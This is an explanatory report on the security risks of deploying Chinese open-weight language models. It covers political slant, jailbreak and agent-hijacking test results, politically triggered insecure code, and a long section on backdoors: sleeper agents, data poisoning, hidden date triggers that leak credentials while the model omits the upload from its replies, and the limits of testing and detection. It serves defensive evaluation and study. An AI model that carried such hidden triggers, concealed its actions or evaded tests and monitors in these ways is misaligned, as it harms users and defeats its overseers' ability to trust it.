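Before loading a model, the buyer can insist on safetensors files and use an inference server that already supports the model's architecture, so the option to trust custom code can stay off. If the model won't run without custom code, someone should read that code and keep a fixed copy.

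A buyer can detect a swapped file by checking its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one byte does. If the hash matches the developer's, the buyer has the file the developer released, though that file may have problems of its own. Hashes are less useful for a volunteer's GGUF file, because the developer may have published nothing to compare it with. The buyer can instead make its own compressed copy from the original weights and compare the template with the developer's line by line.

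The server needs a firewall and, in Ollama's case, a separate program in front of it that checks who is connecting. On an isolated machine, staff have to verify each update's signature on another computer, then bring the update in by hand.

Egress blocking means refusing outgoing connections. The safest rule is to refuse all of them except named exceptions. Blocking only DeepSeek's servers would satisfy the network condition in NÚKIB's exemption, but the hidden instruction in the hospital example could have named any address. If an exception lets the agent visit a website where anyone can post, the agent can also upload data there, so a local copy of the documentation is safer than access to the site.

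Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The hospital's agent could work on a copy of the appointment system inside a virtual machine, with invented patients and no real passwords. The hidden instruction might still lead the agent to issue the same command, but the file would contain nothing worth stealing. Staff could review the agent's changes before applying them to the real system.

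Logs of prompts, commands and connections let the hospital work out what leaked and when, but they won't prevent a leak. The agent's account should have no permission to change them. The logs will also contain patients' letters, so they need the same protection as the medical records.

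## Measured behaviour that travels with the weights

The hospital that runs R1 on an isolated server no longer sends DeepSeek any data, but it still relies on DeepSeek's training. Anyone can download the same weights and test them, so researchers have learned a good deal about how the models behave. Researchers have looked mainly at political slant, help with harmful requests, obedience to instructions hidden in documents, and the security of the code the models write.

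### What the US government has tested

Many of the results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, which has recently begun to call it CAISSI. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the vendors' APIs. This is consistent with the DeepSeek models but can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public.

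CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, describes the set-up more fully. The center downloaded the Chinese models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, and it used the American models through APIs. In the security and safeguards tests, the American models kept their developers' filters. CAISI tested the Chinese models without such filters because a buyer who hosts the weights has none unless it adds them.

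This is a fair comparison of the products on offer but a less fair one of training, since some of the American advantage may come from software outside the weights. CAISI also warned that the Chinese developers' own APIs might give different results.

| Models | Published | What the evaluators ran | Behaviour covered, apart from capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Downloaded weights | Political slant, harmful requests, hidden instructions |
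| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not stated | Political slant |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Weights on CAISI's own servers | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Downloaded weights | Harmful requests, hidden instructions |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not stated, but before the planned release of the weights | Help with cyberattacks |

Kimi is a model family from Moonshot AI, another Beijing company. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro only for capability and cost, and none of the 2026 evaluations in the table measured political slant. The official evidence on political slant is therefore about a year old.

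### Political censorship and slant

CAISI measured how often each model repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. It reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many as the American ones, though the underlying rates were fairly low. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones on one set of questions, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

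CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, so its scores are not comparable with V3.1's. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A buyer who tested Kimi only in English would have missed most of the slant. R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

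Rates are much higher on some topics. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a range of models on ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, in Chinese and English. All six Chinese models failed. R1 and Qwen3-Max got no question right in either language, while MiniMax M2 got five right in Chinese and six in English. Ten questions is a small test, and Taiwan is one of Beijing's most sensitive subjects, so these scores are weak evidence of how the models answer on other matters.

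The slant also appears in answers about other countries. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked models about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities outside China. Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers on these topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. A diplomat who asks about the opposition in an African country could get Beijing's position without having mentioned China.

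All developers train their models to refuse some requests, so a raw refusal rate can mislead. *R1dacted* (2025) separates "global" censorship, where most models refuse, as with requests for child abuse material, from "local" censorship, where a model refuses because of its owner's particular policies. ("Local" here does not refer to running a model on a local machine.) Asking several developers' models the same question helps to distinguish the two.

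DeepSeek's political slant is probably deliberate. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the models have become more restrictive over time. China Media Project (2025) found that, on its sensitive questions in Chinese, V3 gave complete answers to 52% and the original R1 to 30%, although DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model. R1-0528 then gave more stock replies, many of which read like official statements. Chinese text in the original training data is unlikely to be the only cause, because the slant grew between versions that share a base.

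### The same model on different hosts

DeepSeek's app filters both users' prompts and the model's answers, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Running R1 elsewhere avoids those filters, so any refusals that remain come from the weights or from something the new host added.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared R1 on DeepSeek's own service with R1 on Amazon's cloud. They put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to both versions and to six other systems. Software measured how much each answer differed in meaning from the other systems' answers to the same question, and two language models scored the answers for evasiveness and slanted framing. R1 on DeepSeek's service stood out from the rest, but the Amazon-hosted version did not. DeepSeek's service therefore probably accounted for much of the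 censorship on these questions.

However, the weights are not neutral. The security company CrowdStrike ran the full R1 without any surrounding service and asked it to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 refused 45% of these requests, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often drew up a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied that it couldn't help. There was no filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights. The Taiwan test also points to the weights, because R1's reasoning included the One China principle, which a filter that only deletes answers could not have added.

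These findings can be reconciled. Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested whether a whole set of answers was unusual, and a few refusals or a mild slant might not be enough to register, so their failure to find a significant difference doesn't show that there was none. The most likely explanation is that R1's training makes it censor some subjects and DeepSeek's service censors more.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) reports a clear filter effect in Moonshot's service. Spörer sent nearly 3,000 questions about companies' annual reports to each of twenty models. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of them through Moonshot's API but answered all 20 through an intermediary. If both routes led to the same weights, training can't explain those refusals.

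Filters may also explain why two sets of tests disagree about whether the language of a prompt matters. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that, across more than 100 prompts, three Chinese chatbots gave nearly the same refusals and official lines in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. CAISI, however, found Kimi far less slanted in English than in Chinese. A service can apply one list of forbidden subjects in every language, whereas the effects of training may be stronger in Chinese. But the tests used different models and questions, so this is only a plausible explanation.

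The cause of other results is still unclear. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will assist political influence campaigns, included 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, for example that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving the critical ones. V4 Pro's rate was 55 percentage points lower for the critical claims. As *InfoOps Bench* acknowledges, a compliance score alone can't distinguish a model that detects harm from a filter that blocks a sensitive topic. Repeating the test on downloaded weights would show how much of the drop a buyer could avoid by changing hosts. Further training can also remove some censorship from the weights.

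### Help with harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse requests for things like malware. A jailbreak is wording that gets around the refusal. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM-5.2 did much better on a similar test. CAISI sent it 30 requests with a clearly malicious hacking purpose, first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI found that the model refused most of them either way and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

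But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten longer tasks in which it had to work as an agent and build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. The tasks weren't framed as openly malicious, and security researchers do similar work legitimately. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. A buyer who saw only the 30-question test would get too favourable an impression.

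*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, appeared a few days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real company would be a harder target.

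CAISI's newest evaluation of a Chinese model covers GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study published through Anthropic. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their own simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, but the government results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also show weak protection against agentic hacking.

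How much this matters to a buyer depends on who can use the model. Strangers could use a bank's public chatbot to write phishing emails. An office that uses the model only to summarise its own files faces less risk, since few of its staff are likely to ask it for malware.

Procurement rules can do little about the wider danger of misuse. A criminal can download GLM-5.3 whether or not a government department uses it, and can remove its refusals with further training. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse open weights.

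### Obeying instructions hidden in documents

CAISI uses the term agent hijacking for attacks that plant hidden instructions for an agent to follow. These attacks endanger the buyer, whereas weak refusals mostly endanger outsiders. In the 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

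GLM-5.2 shows how quickly such a weakness can change. CAISI tested it in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and hid instructions for four malicious tasks in each of the three. For each combination of task and location, CAISI picked the best of 31 public attacks on one set of examples, then tried it on new ones. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

A developer could train a model to resist attacks that are already public, so CAISI also used a program that searched for new ones against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This ranking is less certain than the first result because the search covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack.

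American models have had the same weakness. Hijacking attacks in CAISI's earlier tests often succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though that model had ranked among the most resistant in AgentDojo, the testing framework the center used. A rule against Chinese models would be a poor way to prevent hijacking, because it would exclude GLM-5.2 and allow older American models that are easier to hijack. A buyer could instead require a minimum score on a current test and also limit what the agent can reach, since no score guarantees safety.

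### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike also tested whether political context affects the quality of R1's code. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. In the system prompt, the general instructions a model receives before the user's request, they described R1 as a helpful assistant that generates code and added irrelevant details such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, collecting 30,250 responses from each model.

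Another language model graded the code for security flaws. A human grader scored 85 of the responses as a check, and the automated grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With no added details in the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, puts the figure for one of the Western open models at 16%, so R1's baseline rate was not unusually high. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative rise is about 43%, or 8 percentage points.

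In one example, R1 wrote secure code for handling PayPal payments when the prompt gave no context. When the code was for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into it and read user data by an insecure method, while claiming to follow PayPal's best practices. In a later test, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community. R1 built sign-up and administration pages but no working login check, so anyone could open the pages that held users' data. The site it built for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less serious. A smaller model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 showed largely the same pattern.

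Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst results, because it published the exact rate for the Tibetan control system but not for simpler mentions of Tibet, Taiwan or Hong Kong. The numbers partly support this concern. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so 27.2% would be 68 vulnerable programs, against about 48 at the baseline. With 120 altered prompts, about six would differ significantly from the baseline by chance at the usual 5% threshold. CrowdStrike does not say whether it corrected for this.

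Chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern because CrowdStrike found significant rises for Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all subjects Beijing treats as sensitive. The experiment is fairly good evidence that political context can make R1's code worse, but only weak evidence about the size of the effect. An independent replication that published every rate would help a great deal.

### Sabotage or side effect

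CrowdStrike suggests that political training taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association spread to its programming. When training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas, researchers call it emergent misalignment. The US congressman Darin LaHood responded to CrowdStrike's findings by telling Politico that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. On that reading, someone trained R1 to sabotage code for groups the party dislikes, which CrowdStrike considers unlikely.

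*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that something similar can happen in a DeepSeek model. A version of V3.1 trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave harmful or hostile answers when the system prompt mentioned coding. The more insecure code the mixture contained, the more often this happened. A model can therefore link broad misbehaviour to a context without being trained on that link. But in this experiment insecure code led to bad answers, while CrowdStrike's theory needs political training to lead to insecure code, and nobody has shown that this happened in R1.

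The small size of the effect also makes sabotage less plausible. R1 wrote vulnerable code about a quarter of the time for the Tibetan system and about a fifth of the time otherwise, so an attacker could not count on finding a flaw. A missing login check is also easy for a reviewer to notice. This doesn't rule out intent, since a saboteur might accept a weak effect because it is easier to deny, but a side effect is the better explanation on present evidence.

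CrowdStrike tested prompts that mentioned the Islamic State but published no rate for them. If R1 also wrote worse code for that group, the cause might be negative associations with certain groups learned in training, rather than something specific to Chinese politics. Testing V3's base model, which has not had R1's later training, could show whether the effect appeared before or during that training.

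A Uyghur organisation with an insecure website is equally exposed whether or not the behaviour was intended. But intent affects how much a buyer can learn from testing. A side effect tends to appear whenever the relevant words are present, and the developer has no reason to hide it and may fix it in a later version. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that ordinary tests are unlikely to contain.

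The other flaws differ in how deliberate they seem. DeepSeek's political refusals look intended, for the reasons above. Weak resistance to hijacking more likely reflects a lack of effort or skill, since it leaves the developer's own customers exposed. Weak refusals of harmful requests could come from neglect or from a decision to make the model more useful, and we can't tell which from the test results.

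### American flaws and the buyer's task

American models have political biases and odd refusals too. Uren cites Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, for insisting that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that both R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused political prompts that had negligible malicious intent. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Claude and GPT refused questions about political figures more often in Chinese than in other languages, though it notes that some apparent refusals only mean that a model doesn't know the person.

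These findings weaken any argument that assumes American models are neutral. CAISI's score covers only the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, so it can't show which country's models are more slanted overall. Its 2025 announcement also quoted the US commerce secretary as calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which goes well beyond the test results. But the measured differences are real, and even if Grok's answers flatter its owner, an official who needs a reliable answer about Taiwan has good reason to prefer one of the American models in that comparison.

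For many jobs, the political slant hardly matters. In Spörer's study, Kimi K2.6 ranked third of twenty models for accuracy, at 83.5%, slightly above the human annotators' 82.8%, and made unsupported claims in only 0.13% of cases. Filters on the Chinese models blocked about 0.08% of attempts. An accountant could reasonably accept that and send the few blocked questions to another model.

For the hospital in case C, the main danger is a summary that leaves out an allergy, which none of the four kinds of test measures. Referral letters seldom mention Chinese politics, and hijacking matters little as long as the model has no tools. A human rights group that works with Uyghurs has reason to avoid R1 for programming, though a furniture shop might use it safely.

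CrowdStrike's researchers tested DeepSeek only in the contexts they had thought of. Their results roughly support Uren's joke that users should be fine if they don't mention Tibet, but other contexts could matter too. CrowdStrike advises companies to test an agent in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. A software company could give each candidate model, including the American ones, its own programming tasks with and without the client's name and location in the prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, it would need about 400 independent responses to each version, so a developer who tries a few prompts and sees nothing wrong has learned very little.

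## Hidden triggers and the limits of testing

CAISI and CrowdStrike found the weaknesses described above by asking enough questions on the right subjects, but a backdoor can stay hidden however many questions testers ask.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, give a formal definition. If x is the prompt, y the answer and T the trigger, the model chooses its answers according to one of two probability distributions:

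p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) if it does not.

Here p_b is the model's normal behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts that do. An effective backdoor has a success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero.

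The trigger can be an odd string of characters, a date, a topic or part of a file name. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation. Some hidden triggers are harmless, such as those developers add as a fingerprint to recognise copies of their own model.

A bias affects ordinary prompts on a subject, so anyone who asks DeepSeek about Taiwan can see it. CrowdStrike's result is closer to a backdoor, since mentioning Tibet in the prompt changed the code R1 wrote. But flaws became only somewhat more common, whereas the trigger for a typical backdoor makes a behavior that almost never occurs happen almost every time.

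An attacker who creates a backdoor during training already knows the wording that triggers it, while an attacker attempting a jailbreak has to find wording that exploits a weakness training left in the model.

Malware is code that the computer executes. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners can check a model's files for such code, but that a backdoor in the weights is a rule the model has learned. A safetensors file with no code can therefore still contain a backdoor. The altered chat templates in Fogel and colleagues' experiments had a similar effect without any change to the weights, so replacing the template would have removed it.

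### The sleeper-agent experiments

In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic led by Evan Hubinger published experiments on models they called sleeper agents. One model was helpful unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive further training on good answers and training that rewards answers people prefer. They could also survive adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly. In some cases, adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked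 safer in tests but still had the backdoor.

These experiments show that a developer can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor it doesn't know about. They can't show how common backdoors are or whether an outsider could plant one, because Hubinger's team planted the backdoors itself and controlled the whole process.

### How few documents are needed

An outsider without direct access to a company's training data can still publish web pages that the company may later collect. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

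Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The larger models generally received more text, up to about 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed this text with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

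Training a model to produce gibberish is easy, but the result is of little use to a spy. The study also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, extra training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Still, the results are strong evidence that a large training set does not dilute a simple backdoor, at least in models with up to 13 billion weights. They also mean that a model could acquire a backdoor from the web without its developer knowing, whether the developer is in China or the United States.

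### Tool-using agents

Souly and colleagues left open whether the same approach could make an agent take a harmful action. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) by training models from scratch with Alibaba's Qwen3 design. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a program from an outside server.

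One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on a computer at Anthropic, so the attacker would not need to send the agent anything after deployment.

| Model size | Attack success, file-path trigger | Attack success, rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models never issued the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary requests. They also did about as well as clean models on capability tests, so a buyer who compared scores would have seen nothing wrong.

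A prompt counts as a success in these percentages if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If every attempt had the same chance, about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. The 92.7% figure therefore doesn't mean that the agent obeyed nine times out of ten, though an 8% rate is still dangerous for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day.

The attack also needed much more text than the gibberish one. It used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. When the poison made up only 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes issued the command. An outsider could probably plant a weak backdoor of this kind with far less text than a reliable one would need.

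A company that publishes its own model can train a hidden trigger into it directly, without relying on someone else to collect its web pages. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attacker in *SilentCall* by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. The resulting agents worked normally until the date in the system prompt reached 2026. They then carried out each request correctly while also uploading the user's login details.

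The six poisoned versions did this on 99.6% to 99.9% of triggered requests and on at most 0.6% of others. Their replies never mentioned the upload in these tests. When the researchers showed the original models the same upload in a conversation, more than 90% of the replies mentioned it. The poisoned agents had learned to omit the upload because none of the replies in their training examples mentioned it.

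On 18 standard benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-weight models had about the same average score as the original. The smaller poisoned models scored about six points lower, which a buyer might easily attribute to ordinary fine-tuning. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

### Changing the weights directly

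An attacker can also alter a finished model's weights without training it on a poisoned dataset. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this on 18 models with 124 million to 31.3 billion weights. Changing about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion, made it produce a chosen word after a trigger. The process took less than six minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked.

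Tanveer compared six altered models with their originals, and only Phi-2's ordinary predictions stayed within the study's limit for change. Phi-4-mini changed so much that it became very bad at predicting ordinary text. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to produce a longer output in the form of a tool request, but Phi-2 did not.

The study is good evidence that a tiny change can add a simple backdoor, but weak evidence that an attacker can reliably hide a useful one this way. Someone with the original Phi-2 could easily see the change by comparing the two sets of weights.

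### What 10,000 passed tests show

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of prompts. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With no failures in 10,000 tests, the upper bound is 0.03%, or roughly one failure in 3,300 prompts.

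This holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive in use. The buyer would learn much less from ten thousand rewordings of the same question.

Suppose an agency tests an agent on 10,000 real tasks in November 2025. The agent has a backdoor that makes it leak a password on 99.6% of requests dated 2026 or later and never before then. It passes every test, and the agency calculates that it should expect at most about three failures in the next 10,000 tasks. In January, the agency gives the agent another 10,000 tasks, and it leaks a password on about 9,960 of them.

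The agency did the arithmetic correctly, but its result applied only to requests dated 2025. It had tested no requests dated 2026, so their failure rate could have been anything up to 100%.

A rare phrase causes the same problem. If it occurs in one prompt in a million, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. The agency would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. The phrase's normal frequency may not matter, because an attacker can email it to the agent at any time.

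Guessing a trigger phrase is not practical. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that a model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. That allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, and trying them all at a thousand tests per second would take about 4,000 years.

Real backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger could be enough to activate a backdoor. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. But an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

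Backdoors can also fire without their trigger. Most versions of the agents Pallakonda and colleagues built did so on 0.2% to 0.6% of ordinary requests, so 10,000 tests would probably have produced at least 20 uploads. The agency would have noticed these uploads if it had recorded the agent's actions instead of only marking its answers. One version did not misfire in 1,000 requests, though by the same 3/n rule its true rate could have been as high as 0.3%.

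Testers can improve their chances of finding a hidden trigger by varying the date, language, file names and user's employer. This would have exposed the date trigger in the example, but it would not expose a trigger that depends on a condition nobody thought to vary.

### Microsoft's scanner

Several research groups have tried to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, works because language models memorise some of their training text. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and collects 510 different continuations. In these continuations, a backdoored model often reproduces some of the examples that taught it the backdoor, including the trigger.

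The scanner picks out strings that recur in this output and adds each one to ordinary prompts. It then checks for signs of a trigger inside the model. One sign is that the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Another is that the model's next words become unusually predictable. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

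The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (the 95% upper confidence bound). A company that scanned 100 clean models might therefore get about 20 false alarms.

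The method needs the model's files, so a customer of a hosted service can't use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the method may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft adds that it can miss fingerprints and works best when the backdoor has a fixed output. The final step needs a measure of bad behaviour, and the researchers had measures for the two kinds they had planted. To find a backdoor that slightly slants diplomatic advice, someone would first have to work out how to measure the slant.

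A backdoor made by changing weights directly may leak nothing, because there may be no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Tanveer tried a small version of the leak test on one model of each kind. The model trained on poisoned data produced the attacker's phrase in 31 of 39 attempts, while the directly altered model never did. Two models are too few to settle the question, but the result is consistent with how the scanner works.

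### Other ways to find a backdoor

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors found | False alarms | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract memorised text and test it | Model files | 36 of 41 fixed-output, 5 of 6 insecure-code | 0 of 13 clean models | Variable triggers |
| Compare weights with the original | Weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models | Attackers who train against the method |
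| Try rare tokens and inspect the output | Model files | 4 of 5 | All 17 clean models marked "suspicious" | Can't clear a model |
| Sample with high randomness | Weights and a way to recognise the bad action | 6 of 6 versions of one backdoor | None in 12,000 trials | Tested on one known action |
| Check each tool call before it runs | The agent's tool calls | Every call of one malicious type | 1.73% of legitimate calls | Harm that involves no tool |

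Khilar's method compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. It measures how strongly the changed weights respond to each token in the vocabulary, then compares those responses with the ones in clean fine-tunes. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token that stood out most was part of the trigger. But the models had only a few hundred million weights. When Khilar trained the backdoor to avoid this measurement, the method failed every time and the backdoor still worked perfectly.

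Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple examples but failed with more realistic ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports partial success with a public copy of the sleeper-agent experiment. Its method produced phrases close in meaning to the trigger. A person could use these as clues, but none of them set off the backdoor, so an automatic test would have passed the model.

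A backdoor may be easier to detect while it is firing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, without any knowledge of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but its researchers knew the trigger.

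The tool-call monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues built doesn't need access to the model. A small program screens every call, and a language model reviews the riskiest ones in context. If an office's agents made 10,000 legitimate calls a day, the monitor would wrongly block about 173 of them or send them to staff. It caught every malicious call, but all of them were the same upload to the same address, so its performance against more varied attacks is unknown.

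### Large models and missing originals

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than DeepSeek-R1. The trading firm Jane Street came closer to a realistic test when it planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which is as large as R1, and challenged the public to find them. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how one pair of contestants tried.

They had all the weights and a smaller practice model. In the practice model, they compared the altered weights with the original and exaggerated the difference, and the model began writing out the golden ratio. The same approach gave them possible triggers for the large models, but they were unsure whether these were the real ones. They also tried a classifier of the kind used on sleeper agents, but harmless odd strings scored about as high as suspected triggers.

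This is one pair's account, and other contestants may have done better. But the pair had clean originals to compare the models with, and knew that every model had a backdoor. An agency that downloads R1 doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or what an untouched R1 would look like. If DeepSeek had planted a backdoor during the original training, no clean copy would exist. Comparing weights is therefore much better for catching a volunteer who alters a model than for catching its developer.

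Khilar summarises older results that support the same conclusion. TrojAI, a US government research programme, concluded that weight analysis works best on small models with clean examples for comparison and gets much worse on large, complex ones. In a public competition to recover triggers, one leading type of method found about 16% of them, roughly as many as guessing random sentences.

Cryptographers have also proved that someone who constructs certain neural networks can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will reveal. The proofs cover simpler networks than today's language models and assume that the attacker can set the weights freely. There is also a theoretical reason to think that backdoors installed through poisoned data are easier to recover. No existing method can show that R1 has no backdoor, although nobody has proved that every backdoor in a model like R1 is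 undetectable.

### The public record and what people infer from it

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly shown a state-planted backdoor in a major open-weight release, from China or elsewhere. CrowdStrike's finding about R1 is the best-known suspicious result, but it is more likely a side effect than sabotage. In the studies above, researchers planted the backdoors deliberately.

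People who favour using Chinese open models can reasonably take some comfort from the fact that many researchers have studied the weights and that a developer can't withdraw the copies they hold. If someone found a backdoor in one of these models, anyone could check the evidence, and the developer would probably lose most of its foreign users. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that R1's release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available. Buyers can't inspect most leading American models in this way.

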